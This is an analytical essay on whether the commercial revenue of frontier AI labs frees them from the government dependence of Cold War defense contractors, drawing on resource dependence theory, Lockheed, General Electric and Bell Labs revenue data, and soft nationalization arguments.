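# Does commercial revenue free frontier AI labs from the government dependence of Cold War defense contractors?

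## What is being compared, and what counts as dependence?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The leading American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several writers on AI policy compare them to Cold War defense contractors, firms such as Lockheed that built aircraft and missiles largely for the US government. These writers expect the government to gain control over the labs much as it did over the contractors, by becoming a customer too important to lose. The main objection is that the labs earn almost all their money from other customers.

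In June 2025 the US Defense Department hired OpenAI to build prototype AI tools for warfighting and office work. OpenAI said the contract had a $200 million ceiling, the most it can pay. OpenAI's sales were then about $10 billion a year, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*, so the ceiling equaled about 2% of one year's sales. The labs have grown a great deal since. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A $200 million contract paid in full over those nine months would have supplied 0.6% of that revenue.

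### The argument from the main customer

Written out in steps, the Cold War comparison looks like this:

1. During the Cold War the government was the main customer of the big weapons makers.
2. A main customer can dictate terms to its supplier.
3. The AI labs are becoming suppliers to the government.
4. So the labs will come under government control, as the weapons makers did.

An essay from 2026, *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, argues for something very close to this. Lockheed started out building civil planes and now gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, by the essay's count, against 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. The essay's author expects the labs to move in Lockheed's direction because defense money is steadier than commercial money. Contracts run for years and do not disappear when a rival releases a better model. A lab that wants classified work also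 has to hire people with security clearances and set up separate offices for them, and once its software sits inside a classified network, the agency using it finds switching very expensive. (That last point helps the lab as much as the government. An agency that cannot easily switch supplier is itself dependent.)

People who raise the revenue objection can accept the history of Cold War contractors and agree that a main customer has power over its supplier. They dispute that the government is becoming the labs' main customer. Many firms sell to the government without depending on it for their income, and a customer that accounts for 2% of a firm's sales is not its main customer.

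Lockheed took about fifty years to move from civil planes to government work, so a low government share of revenue today does not rule out a high one later. But that share also depends on how fast the rest of the business grows, and the essay's revenue figure quickly became outdated. The essay compared the Pentagon's 2026 budget request for AI and autonomous systems, $13.4 billion, with Anthropic's annualized revenue of roughly $14 billion in February 2026. By November, Anthropic was reporting $81 billion on a similar measure, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Government purchases from Anthropic would have had to grow nearly sixfold in nine months to remain the same share of its revenue.

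Even if the revenue objection is entirely correct, it removes only one reason to expect government control of the labs. There may be other reasons that have nothing to do with government purchases.

### Soft nationalization and the case against control

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, set out such a reason in 2024. They contrast total nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of firms, with what they call soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over private firms through many separate levers without a change of ownership. A lever is something the government can give, withhold or forbid to change a firm's conduct. They argue that private American labs lead in a technology with large military and economic effects, and that the US government, which puts a very high priority on technological superiority, will want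 more say over the labs as their models improve. Cheng and Katzke think an outright takeover is unlikely because it would disrupt the companies whose lead the government wants to keep and would meet heavy legal and political resistance, and because milder measures would probably be enough.

They sort the levers into thirteen groups. Government contracts are a single entry, at the mild end of one group. Other entries include inspections, officials stationed inside the labs, approval before large training runs, limits on who may buy access to a model, caps on computing power, compulsory clearances for key researchers, and special shares that carry a veto. The revenue objection does little to weaken this thesis, because a lab with no government customers could still need permission to train its next model.

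Another weakness of the thesis is its breadth. An early reader pointed out that contracts and some forms of oversight seem too weak to count as nationalization, and that most American industries are substantially regulated without anyone calling them nationalized. Cheng and Katzke conceded that the label suits many of the levers badly. If almost any government action counts as a step toward soft nationalization, the prediction is hard to disprove. Cheng and Katzke do not recommend the levers or claim to know which ones the government will choose.

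By June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* was describing soft nationalization as already under way. In the essay's account, the government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then authority to set conditions on training runs and releases. Labs later take on classified development work and come to rely on defense and intelligence purchases, and the government gets priority over hardware and power. A formal takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes. According to the essay, the likely result resembles the defense industry, with "private ownership, public dependence". Unlike in the argument about main customers, reliance on government purchases comes late in this sequence, when officials already have a say over what a lab may release.

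The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes government control of AI in every form. It uses "soft" nationalization more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" between the government and the labs. It does not dispute that such control could happen, but argues that it would be harmful. Officials would end up picking winners, and firms would work to please politicians to keep protection or procurement contracts. R Street also argues that the United States would lose the private competition that gave it its lead, and that governments could try to make models favor some opinions over others. It prefers to address AI's problems through broad-based taxes and regulation that applies to everyone.

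Two of R Street's examples are relevant to what counts as dependence. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses over news coverage that displeased him. Television stations do not rely on sales to the government for their income, but the commission can threaten them because they cannot broadcast without a license.

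### Power as the other side's dependence

Sociologists have a definition of dependence that covers the customer and the licensing office alike. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that people talk of power as if it were a trait of a person or group. To call someone powerful means little, he argued, until one adds over whom. He therefore defined power through the relation between two parties. A depends on B more strongly the more A wants something that B can provide or block, and less strongly the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and it equals A's dependence on B. In Emerson's notation, where P stands for power and D for dependence, the relation is a pair of equations:

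Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when one party makes a demand the other dislikes, so a quiet relationship between a lab and the government doesn't prove that the lab is independent. Dependence can run both ways, so the lab may have power as well. If an agency relies on a lab's model to defend its networks, the lab can resist demands that a more replaceable supplier would have to accept. Emerson calls the difference between the two parties' power a power advantage.

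The weaker party can try to narrow that difference by placing less value on what the stronger party provides, finding other sources for it, making the stronger party want more from the relationship, or cutting off the stronger party's alternatives. A lab under pressure could give up government work, sell more to private companies, make its model harder for agencies to do without, or agree with its rivals that none of them will accept the disputed terms. An agreement among rivals is hard to sustain. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the same day in February 2026 that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. Emerson also writes that the weaker party can ease the strain without reducing the imbalance, by changing its values until the demand no longer hurts. A lab that quietly rewrote its usage rules before anyone asked would be an example, and an outsider looking for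 open conflict would miss it.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the idea to firms and other organizations. Their approach, resource dependence theory, breaks dependence into parts that a researcher can look for separately:

- the size of the exchange, as a proportion of everything the firm buys or everything it sells;
- how critical the resource is, meaning how well the firm could keep functioning without it, or without the market for its product;
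- who controls the resource, whether by owning it, by deciding who gets access, or by making and enforcing rules about its use;
- what alternatives exist, and how many other parties could supply the same thing.

Revenue share measures only the size of the exchange. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Nienhüser (2008) stresses that a resource can make up a very small part of a firm's needs or costs and still be critical if the firm cannot function without it.

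A hypothetical company shows that the size of a business relationship can differ greatly from how critical it is. A maker of hospital pumps sells $100 million worth a year and spends $80 million, leaving a profit of $20 million. Of the spending, $60 million varies with output and $20 million is fixed. One hospital chain buys 30% of the pumps. A small workshop supplies a rubber seal for $800,000 a year, or 1% of the company's spending, but every pump needs the seal, and regulators would take a year to approve a replacement.

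If the hospital chain leaves, the company loses $30 million in sales but saves $18 million in costs. Profit falls by $12 million, to $8 million, or by less if other hospitals buy some of the spare pumps. If the workshop stops delivering, the company sells nothing for a year but still has to pay its fixed costs. Its $20 million profit becomes a $20 million loss, a drop of $40 million. The workshop can therefore ask for much more than the hospital chain can before the company would rather refuse.

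The result depends heavily on the alternatives. If a second approved seal were on the market and the delay were only two weeks, the workshop's departure would cost the pump company about $1.5 million, and the workshop would lose most of its power. That power also depends on what the workshop would lose by leaving. If the pump company is its only customer, stopping deliveries would ruin the workshop, whereas a government office loses no sales when it withholds a permit.

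### How well the theory holds up

Pfeffer and Salancik had evidence that the size of a customer's share of sales matters as well, some of it from firms that sold to governments. One study asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. The larger the government's share of a firm's sales, the more its manager was willing to give up. Another study looked at how American defense contractors replied to women seeking employment when the government wanted contractors to comply with affirmative action laws. The contractors that depended more on the government gave more positive replies.

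These findings support the claim that a main customer tends to get its way. They also support the revenue objection, since the firms that sold little to the government complied less. Neither study is very strong evidence, because the Israeli managers were answering a hypothetical question and both studies found correlations, which other differences between the firms might explain. The demands were also fairly mild. Accepting a lower return on one investment or giving an applicant a fairer reply is a much smaller concession than giving up control over a firm's main product.

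Reviews of the wider research are favorable, with reservations. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall, but finds that it doesn't systematically explain when organizations comply and when they try to escape. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that most cited it only in passing. Researchers had largely neglected what Wry and his coauthors regard as the book's most distinctive idea, that an organization answers to many outside parties whose demands conflict. For example, a lab that gives in to the Pentagon may anger its staff or its foreign customers. Commercial customers therefore give a lab both another source of income and reasons to refuse the government's demands.

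Nobody has a formula that turns these elements into a single score. Emerson left exactly how desire and alternatives combine as a question for research. The theory can help us judge which of two dependencies is stronger, but we cannot use it to calculate how independent a lab is.

### Measuring the money

One measure of dependence is the government revenue share, which is a firm's income from government customers divided by its total income over the same period. Comparing the full value of a multiyear contract with a single year of sales overstates the share. For a lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, the share also depends on whether the calculation uses the lab's income or the parent company's.

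A contract ceiling is the most a contract can pay, and the government may commit or spend far less. The award notice for OpenAI's 2025 contract, reproduced in the contract database HigherGov, lists a value of $200,000,000 but only $1,999,998 obligated, or legally committed, at signing. Breaking Defense (2025) also reported both figures. The committed money was 1% of the ceiling, or about 0.02% of OpenAI's yearly sales rate. The department could add more later, so the ceiling is an upper limit on the government's share of OpenAI's income and the first obligation is a lower limit.

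Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve. In a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue actually earned. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Four quarters at that pace would make $68 billion, but the November run rate was $81 billion. A $200 million contract is 0.25% of that run rate and about 0.6% of actual revenue over the nine months. The run rate also assumes that recent sales will last, and Ehsan notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply.

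Monopsony means a market with a single buyer, which is different from a firm earning most of its revenue from one buyer. An aircraft company could sell bombers to the only government allowed to buy them and still earn most of its money from airliners. Its bomber division would depend entirely on that government, but the company as a whole would not. Chatbots and coding tools have a vast number of buyers, while a model for an American classified network has only the US government, even if several agencies sign the contracts.

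The same two questions therefore apply to the Cold War firms and the labs. How much income would a firm lose if the government stopped buying, and how much of it would other customers replace? What else could the government withhold or forbid? For the labs, the Cairo Review essay lists chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. For each, it matters whether a lab can keep running without it, whether the government really controls it, and how long it would take to find a substitute.

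## How much of their income did Cold War weapons makers get from the government?

Companies that specialized in military aircraft and missiles got most of their income from the US government during the Cold War. In 1962, orders from the Defense Department and NASA equaled 81% of Lockheed's sales and 97% of McDonnell Aircraft's. But some of the Pentagon's largest suppliers sold mainly to private customers. Military and space orders equaled 21% of General Electric's sales that year and only 4% of AT&T's. Today's AI labs look much more like AT&T than Lockheed in the share of revenue they get from the government.

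### Shares in the 1960s

The 1962 figures come from *An Exploratory Analysis of Defense/Space Companies* (Weidenbaum, 1965), which took the 35 companies with the most Pentagon and NASA orders and divided each one's orders from those agencies by its total sales. Besides McDonnell and Lockheed, the companies with high ratios included Grumman at 92% and North American Aviation at 75%. Boeing and General Dynamics were both at about 65%, and Douglas Aircraft was at 58%. McDonnell and Douglas later merged, and their combined ratio for 1962 works out to 71%. General Motors was at the low end, with 3%.

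A company could do a great deal of military work and still get only a small share of its income from it. AT&T received $478.5 million in military orders, about $100 million more than McDonnell, but its telephone business brought its total sales to $11.7 billion. The Department of Defense's *100 Companies Receiving the Largest Dollar Volume of Prime Contract Awards* for fiscal year 1959 ranked General Electric fourth with $914 million, just ahead of Lockheed with $899 million. During the Vietnam War, Time's *Defense* printed a later version of the list, with General Electric fourth, AT&T eighth and General Motors ninth. These rankings measure how much the Pentagon bought from each company, so they are a poor guide to how much the company depended on the Pentagon.

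Aircraft and missile makers as a group depended heavily on the government. Federal agencies accounted for about 81% of the aerospace industry's sales in 1966, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1967* (1967).

### Shares at the end of the Cold War

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the federal Defense Conversion Commission studied how contractors would cope with smaller military budgets. For that study, *Defense Drawdown* (Platt, 1993) examined 25 of the largest prime contractors, which contract directly with the government for a weapon or system and hire subcontractors for parts of the work. It sorted them by the share of their 1991 revenue that came from defense and space, using classes devised by the forecasting firm DRI/McGraw-Hill.

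| Class | Range | Companies and their shares in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely exposed | 70% or more | Alliant Techsystems 100%, Grumman 90.8%, Northrop 89.6%, Martin Marietta 85.6%, Lockheed 85.0%, General Dynamics 84.6%, Loral 75.3% |
| Highly exposed | 30–70% | McDonnell Douglas 55.1%, Raytheon 53.9%, Hughes 49.6%, Litton 46.9%, Textron 43.8%, Rockwell 43.6%, TRW 39.3%, FMC 30.1% |
| Moderately exposed | 15–30% | Texas Instruments 27.9%, Unisys 27.0%, United Technologies 25.9%, Westinghouse 25.4%, Boeing 19.9%, Allied Signal 18.7%, General Electric 12.3% |
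| Minimally exposed | under 15% | ITT 5.9%, General Motors 5.6%, GTE 5.1% |

(General Electric's 12.3% belongs in the lowest class by the study's own cutoffs, but Platt lists it one class higher.)

Platt calculated that defense supplied 25% of the combined revenue of the 25 companies on the list ($106.6 billion of $426.7 billion), and warned against assuming that big military contractors were all "defense-dependent". The typical company on the list had a higher share, because the biggest companies count the most in Platt's figure. General Motors and General Electric alone brought in 43% of the combined revenue, and without them the defense share rises to 38%. If every company counts equally, the average is 46%, and the median company, Rockwell, had a share of 44%. The total may count Hughes's revenue twice, because Hughes belonged to General Motors but is listed separately. Removing the Hughes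 entry only lowers the overall share from 25.0% to 24.3%.

Even so, a good deal of the weapons money went to companies that could have survived without it. The seven extremely exposed firms took in 31% of the group's defense and space revenue, while the ten firms with shares below 30% took in 35%. General Electric's military and space business, at $7.3 billion, was about the same size as General Dynamics' at $7.4 billion. Without that business, General Electric would still have had $52 billion in revenue and General Dynamics about $1.4 billion.

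The argument from the main customer starts with the claim that the government was the main customer of the big weapons makers. That is true of Lockheed, Grumman and General Dynamics, but not of many of the other companies that armed the United States.

Working for the Pentagon did not always make a company more dependent on it. Boeing's orders from the Pentagon and NASA equaled 65% of its sales in 1962, not far below the share at Lockheed, which *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* uses as its model for the labs. Unlike Lockheed, Boeing then became less dependent, because its commercial business grew much faster than its military one. By 1991 it was one of only two American makers of large airliners, and defense and space made up only 20% of its $29 billion in revenue.

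### Why one company can have several shares

The 1962 and 1991 figures measure slightly different things, and the two measures can give very different results. *Defense Companies*, a 1992 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, lists total sales and Pentagon contract awards for the leading contractors in 1990. General Dynamics had awards of $6.3 billion and sales of $10.2 billion, a ratio of 62%. Lockheed had awards of $3.6 billion and sales of $9.9 billion, or 36%. Yet the chapter also includes Lockheed among the companies that relied on the US government for more than half of their sales.

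| Company | Pentagon and NASA orders as a share of sales, 1962 | Pentagon awards as a share of sales, 1990 | Defense and space share of revenue, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | 81% | 36% | 85% |
| General Dynamics | 65% | 62% | 85% |
| McDonnell Douglas | 71% (predecessors combined) | 51% | 55% |
| Boeing | 65% | 8% | 20% |
| General Electric | 21% | 10% | 12% |
| General Motors | 3% | 4% | 6% |

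Timing probably explains much of Lockheed's gap. An award is a promise to buy. The company records the sale later, as it does the work or delivers the product, and a large weapons contract can take years to complete. Lockheed's sales in 1990 therefore included work on contracts from the military buildup of the 1980s, while its awards reflected the cuts that followed. According to figures in Platt, Lockheed's awards fell from $5.6 billion in fiscal year 1987 to $2.7 billion in 1991, when they equaled 27% of its sales. That ratio was low because the government was ordering less, so it doesn't measure the government's share of Lockheed's income or show that the company was becoming independent.

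During a buildup, dividing contract awards by sales overstates the government's share of a company's income. *Economics of Defense Procurement* lists almost $6 billion in military contracts for Boeing between July 1950 and the end of 1955. Boeing's total sales from the start of 1950 through the end of 1955 were less than $4.2 billion, so the awards equaled about 143% of sales, which is impossible as a share of income.

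The ratio can also change sharply from one year to the next. General Dynamics's ratio rose from 62% in 1990 to 90% in 1991, though the company still mainly made warplanes, submarines, tanks and missiles.

A second problem is that the 1990 figures cover only Pentagon awards. Rockwell's equaled 18% of its sales, but the company was also NASA's largest contractor, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that Rockwell too made more than half of its sales to the government.

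Subcontracts further distort the figures, as Weidenbaum warned. If Boeing wins a bomber contract and pays another company to build the tail, the whole award is recorded under Boeing's name. The tail maker appears to have a private customer, although the money comes from the Pentagon and would stop if the Pentagon canceled the bomber. In fiscal year 1959, the leading contractors that reported their subcontracts passed on 49.6% of their military receipts to other firms, according to the Department of Defense.

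Revenue from defense and space business is a better measure of dependence than awards, because it counts income in the year the company earned it. But it classifies sales by what the company sold, so a fighter built for a foreign air force would presumably count as defense revenue even though the US government did not pay for it. The best measure would be the share of revenue that came from the government, including sales made through other contractors, but not every company published enough to calculate it.

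None of this affects the contrast between Lockheed and General Motors. The difference is large on every measure except the misleading one from 1990, and even on that measure Lockheed's ratio is nine times as high.

### How a high share became control

The Pentagon gained more influence over how the specialized contractors ran their businesses than a large customer automatically has, because several features of the weapons market reinforced one another.

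The Pentagon was the only customer for many of the weapons makers' products. Platt gives aircraft carriers, supersonic bombers, intercontinental missiles and nuclear submarines as examples. If the Air Force did not want a company's new bomber, the company could not sell it to an airline. The Pentagon also bought ordinary goods such as food, clothing and office equipment, which made up 30% of its contract dollars in fiscal year 1983. Companies selling those goods had plenty of other buyers, so their contracts gave the Pentagon much less power over them.

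Bombers had no market price because there was only one buyer, so the Pentagon and the contractor negotiated the price. The Pentagon also set rules for contractors' accounts, which auditors could check. In the 1960s the government could decide how much profit a company could keep after the work was finished, a process called renegotiation. Weidenbaum called this a very basic power in an economy that runs on profit.

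The Pentagon also financed much of the work. Building a warplane takes years, and a company has to pay its workers and suppliers long before it delivers anything. Through progress payments, the Pentagon reimbursed contractors for part of their costs as the work progressed. When Platt wrote, the usual rate was 85% for large contractors and 90% for small businesses. Contractors could borrow from banks instead, but they could not charge the interest to the government contract, which gave them a strong reason to take the Pentagon's money.

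The Pentagon could therefore sharply change how much of their own money contractors needed by changing the payment rate. If a contractor spends $100 million before its first delivery, it has to find $10 million of its own at a rate of 90% and $25 million at 75%, even though the weapon's price and the amount of work are the same. The Pentagon cut the rate for new contracts from 90% to 80% in May 1985 and to 75% in October 1986. It then raised the rate to 80% in 1988 and to 85% in 1991. Platt reports that progress payments and advances could equal as much as 60% of a contractor's total assets.

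The government supplied factories and research money too. Weidenbaum compared six large aerospace companies with six commercial manufacturers with similar total sales. The aerospace companies owned plant and equipment worth 7% of their sales, compared with 26% for the commercial manufacturers, because the aerospace companies used so much government property. The government paid for about 90% of research and development in the aerospace companies' industries and 40% in the rest of industry. An aerospace company that wanted to leave the weapons business would have had to pay for equipment and research that the government had been providing.

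Because the government paid the costs, it claimed a say in how companies spent the money. Procurement rules covered financial reporting, project planning, overtime, foreign purchases, patents, pay rates and gifts to charity. In one dispute, a contractor wanted to rent its computers because new models quickly made old ones obsolete. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, thought buying them would be cheaper. It argued that since the government bore most of the rental cost, the government should have the right to manage the equipment. Platt, drawing on Weidenbaum's later work, says the Pentagon took over many decisions that managers would make in a commercial company. It chose which weapons the company made, influenced where its capital came from and supervised its internal operations.

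Contractors found it hard to move into commercial markets because the government owned much of their research, their machines were built to make weapons, and their staff had spent their careers working for one customer. They also had high overhead costs because they needed many people to handle the government's rules. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that skill in dealing with those rules was no help in commercial markets and could be a handicap. Weidenbaum found that when military orders fell in the mid-1960s, the big contractors went to conferences on converting to civilian work but mostly waited for the government to ask them for something else. One result was contracts to run training centers for the Job Corps, a federal program for young people.

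Weidenbaum thought these firms were so closely tied to the government that it was sometimes justified to call them "semi-nationalized". A power company could argue its case before an independent commission, but a weapons maker's regulator was also its customer and wrote the rules into the contract. This is close to what writers on AI now call soft nationalization, except that nearly all of the Pentagon's power over the weapons makers depended on their need for its contracts.

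Weidenbaum compared only twelve companies, and some of the differences may reflect the nature of aerospace work as much as the identity of the customer. The aerospace firms were also profitable despite government control. They earned 2.2 cents on each dollar of sales, compared with 5.2 cents for the commercial firms. But their shareholders had less money tied up in the business because the firms used government property, and they earned a higher return on that money, 13.8% a year compared with 9.2%. Accepting the government's terms was a good deal for many owners, which may help explain why managers tolerated so much supervision.

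### What the contractors could do in return

The Pentagon needed its suppliers too. It had no large system of state arsenals to replace them, and a company that had spent years developing a missile could finish it faster and more cheaply than a newcomer. Weidenbaum counted this among the contractors' main bargaining strengths. In 1971 the government guaranteed bank loans to keep Lockheed in business.

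Contractors could also threaten to leave. The Office of Technology Assessment describes two such threats from the early 1990s, when the Navy planned to cut orders for its new Seawolf submarine from three a year to one. General Dynamics threatened to close its submarine yard unless it got every Seawolf contract. Tenneco, which owned the rival yard, said it would leave the submarine business unless it got half. The Navy could not satisfy both companies, but losing either would have left it with a single supplier.

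Across the industry as a whole, however, the Pentagon had more bargaining power. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to a dinner, later known as the Last Supper, where they said that spending would fall much further and urged the companies to merge. Perry later said that the Pentagon expected companies to go out of business and would "stand by and watch it happen". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), 51 separate companies had by then become five. When two of the five, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, tried to merge, the Pentagon and the Justice Department moved to stop them, fearing that the Pentagon would have too few suppliers in fields such as electronic warfare.

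The Pentagon's own budget made up almost all of the market that officials at the time insisted would decide which companies survived. By cutting its purchases, the Pentagon could push dozens of companies to sell themselves or merge without directly ordering any of them to. Many mergers had already taken place before the dinner.

### Did the government control General Electric in the same way?

General Electric was the third-largest Pentagon contractor in 1989, but only about a sixth of the whole corporation's 1990 sales were to the government. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, describes its aerospace division, GE Aerospace, as essentially a defense company. The division's workforce fell from 46,000 at the start of 1989 to 38,000 by April 1991 as military spending declined. Profits from General Electric's other divisions did little for the aerospace workers in Pittsfield, Massachusetts,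 where GE Aerospace lost 3,000 jobs in a single year.

The division therefore depended on the Pentagon about as much as General Dynamics did, but its parent company did not. According to Platt, the forecasting firm behind the exposure classes, DRI/McGraw-Hill, expected companies in General Electric's class to respond to the cuts by buying more defense businesses or getting rid of the ones they had. A parent with that choice can refuse terms that would ruin its commercial business. General Dynamics had no comparable commercial business.

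The Pentagon would also have struggled to use a military contract to influence the rest of General Electric if the company kept its military work separate. Kelley and Watkins describe a widely held belief that diversified firms had separate managers, workers, factories and accounts for military production. But the Office of Technology Assessment notes that GE Aircraft Engines combined its military and commercial work in everything except marketing while still meeting the Pentagon's requirements. In that division, government rules applied to an operation that also served airlines, its larger customer.

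General Electric accepted government supervision of its military work, and some of that supervision probably affected its commercial engine business. But the Pentagon had far less control over General Electric than over Lockheed or McDonnell, where its choices determined most of what the company made. Weidenbaum's evidence of "semi-nationalized" firms does not apply to General Electric, because it comes from six aerospace companies that each got at least half of their sales from military and space work.

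### Lockheed Martin today

Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and the combined company is now the usual example of a business that depends on government money. People often overstate how much of its revenue comes from the government. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Lockheed Martin got 97% of its revenue from federal contracts and was "basically an arm of the US government". Bloomberg's *Lutnick Sparks Rally in Defense Stocks After Ownership Comment* (2025) pointed out that the company's own figure for the US government's share in 2024 was 73%. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* gives 92.5%. Numbers that high are plausible only if they include sales to foreign governments.

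The US government accounted for 72% of Lockheed Martin's $75.0 billion in sales, or about $54 billion, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report*. The Defense Department made up 63% of sales and other federal agencies 9%. The other 28%, about $21 billion, came mainly from allied governments, with some commercial sales.

Those foreign sales do not give Lockheed Martin as much independence as private customers would. The company needs US permission to export weapons, and some allies buy through a program in which the US government signs the contract for them. The F-35 fighter brings in 27% of all sales. The US plans to buy 2,456 of them, and allied air forces fly it too. If the US government stopped supporting the F-35, the company could lose many foreign orders as well as its American ones.

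The government also still reviews and approves contractors' accounting and purchasing systems, and it can still cancel a contract whenever it likes, though it usually has to cover the company's costs. If Lockheed Martin starts work before the two sides have agreed on a price, the government can impose the terms, and it has done so before.

In January 2026 President Trump tried to extend this control to what contractors pay their shareholders. Executive Order 14372, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), directs the defense secretary to identify underperforming contractors. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026) explains that a listed company could not pay dividends or buy back its own shares until it fixed the problem. Future contracts would also have to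 tie executives' pay to performance. The limit on shareholder payouts would be a serious restriction for Lockheed Martin, which paid $13.35 of the $21.49 it earned per share in 2025 as dividends. The company expected the department to write the rule into its contracts.

A ban on dividends applies to a whole company, even if little of its business is military. A company that gets 2% of its sales from the Pentagon could turn down the contract and keep paying dividends, but Lockheed Martin would risk most of its sales by doing so.

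## Why did Bell Labs do so much military work when AT&T earned most of its money elsewhere?

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. It invented the transistor, the basic component of computer chips, and also designed radar, sonar and missile defenses for the armed forces. In some years military work made up 40% of the laboratory's budget, although military orders equaled only about 4% of AT&T's sales in 1962. Bell Labs is therefore the closest Cold War parallel to an AI lab that earns its money commercially.

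### How large was the military share?

AT&T owned local telephone companies across the country and ran the long-distance lines between them. It also owned Western Electric, which made telephones and switching equipment, and the two companies jointly owned Bell Labs. The share of work that was military differed greatly among the three.

| Part of the business | Period | Military share |
|---|---|---|
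| AT&T | 1962 | 4% of sales |
| Western Electric | 1962 | roughly 16–20% of sales (estimate) |
| Bell Labs | Second World War | about 75% of its work |
| Bell Labs | some years, probably in the 1950s or 1960s | 40% of its budget |

The AT&T figure is Weidenbaum's. The Western Electric figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that all of AT&T's $478.5 million in military orders went to Western Electric, and that Western Electric's sales were between a fifth and a quarter the size of AT&T's.

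The wartime figure comes from Jon Gertner's history of Bell Labs, *The Idea Factory*, quoted in *AT&T and the government have been ‘friends’ for a really long time* (Matthews, 2015). Gertner writes that the laboratory had turned to war work by 1940, which seems early, since the United States didn't enter the war until December 1941. The staff grew from 4,600 to 9,000, according to an exhibit at Morven, a museum in New Jersey. If three-quarters of the larger staff did war work, that would have been 6,750 people, more than the whole laboratory had employed before, with 2,250 left to work on telephones.

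Gertner gave the 40% figure in an interview, Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* (2012), and said only that it applied to "some years", so it is probably closer to a peak than an average. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reports that Bell Labs had about 11,000 employees and that 85% of its scientists and engineers were developing particular devices and systems "for use in the telephone system, or by the military". It doesn't separate the two groups, so it doesn't show how many people did military work.

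The other 15%, about 500 people, did the research that made Bell Labs famous. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, puts research at about 12% of the budget. If none of that research was military, then in a year when the armed forces paid for 40% of the budget, they paid for about 45% of the work other than research. Most of the military work was engineering on large projects, such as the Nike missiles and the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations in the Arctic.

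The 40% and the 4% are compatible because Bell Labs was small beside its parent. Noll reports that research and development cost about 2.8% of the Bell System's revenue in the mid-1960s. At that rate, AT&T's 1962 sales of $11.7 billion imply a research budget of about $328 million. If this sum included the military work, 40% of it would be $131 million, or 1.1% of AT&T's sales. If the military money was additional, 40% of the combined budget would be about $218 million, or 1.9% of sales. The calculation mixes figures from different years, but on either assumption AT&T could have lost all of the laboratory's military income with little effect on its revenue.

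Bell Labs itself would have noticed the loss of military work. As a separate company with a 40% military share, it would have belonged to the "highly exposed" class in Platt's study of defense contractors, alongside TRW and Rockwell. But its parent, AT&T, could move the same engineers to telephone equipment and pay them with revenue from telephone customers.

### How telephone bills paid for the laboratory

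AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Federal and state governments let it operate with almost no competition, and in return regulators controlled what it charged. They usually let a telephone company collect enough to cover its approved costs and earn a set return on the money it had invested in its network.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running its network and has $200 million invested in it, on which the regulator allows a 7% return. It may collect $114 million a year from its customers. If it spends another $3 million on research and the regulator accepts the expense, it may collect $117 million, so its profit is $14 million either way. A company in a competitive market that raised its prices to pay for distant research might lose customers to a cheaper rival, but AT&T's customers had no rival to switch to.

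The physicist Michael Riordan told Marketplace's *Bell Labs, the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022) that the first minute of a coast-to-coast call once cost a dollar, and that three cents of it went to research and development. That is close to Noll's 2.8%, although Noll's figure covers all revenue, not just long-distance calls. According to Noll, Western Electric paid for most of the development work and could recover the cost through the prices it charged AT&T's telephone companies.

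This income was steady as well as large. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010), Riordan argues that the income let managers support risky projects that might not pay off for decades. The armed forces benefited too. When the Army wanted a missile system, it could hire an organization whose staff, buildings and knowledge had already been paid for by telephone customers.

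The same arrangement gave governments influence over AT&T even when they bought nothing from it. A regulator could refuse to count an expense, lower the return AT&T was allowed to earn, or let competitors in. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, military contracts were a small exchange for AT&T, while permission to run the telephone network was a critical resource with no substitute.

### What military money changed about the transistor

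The transistor is a good test of what government money bought, because Bell Labs began the work for its own reasons. Mervin Kelly, the research director and later president of the laboratory, wanted to replace the huge numbers of relays and amplifiers in the long-distance network. According to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011), the Defense Department did not directly fund the invention, which came in late 1947. Mowery draws partly on the historian Thomas Misa's standard study of the military's role, which covers 1948 to 1958.

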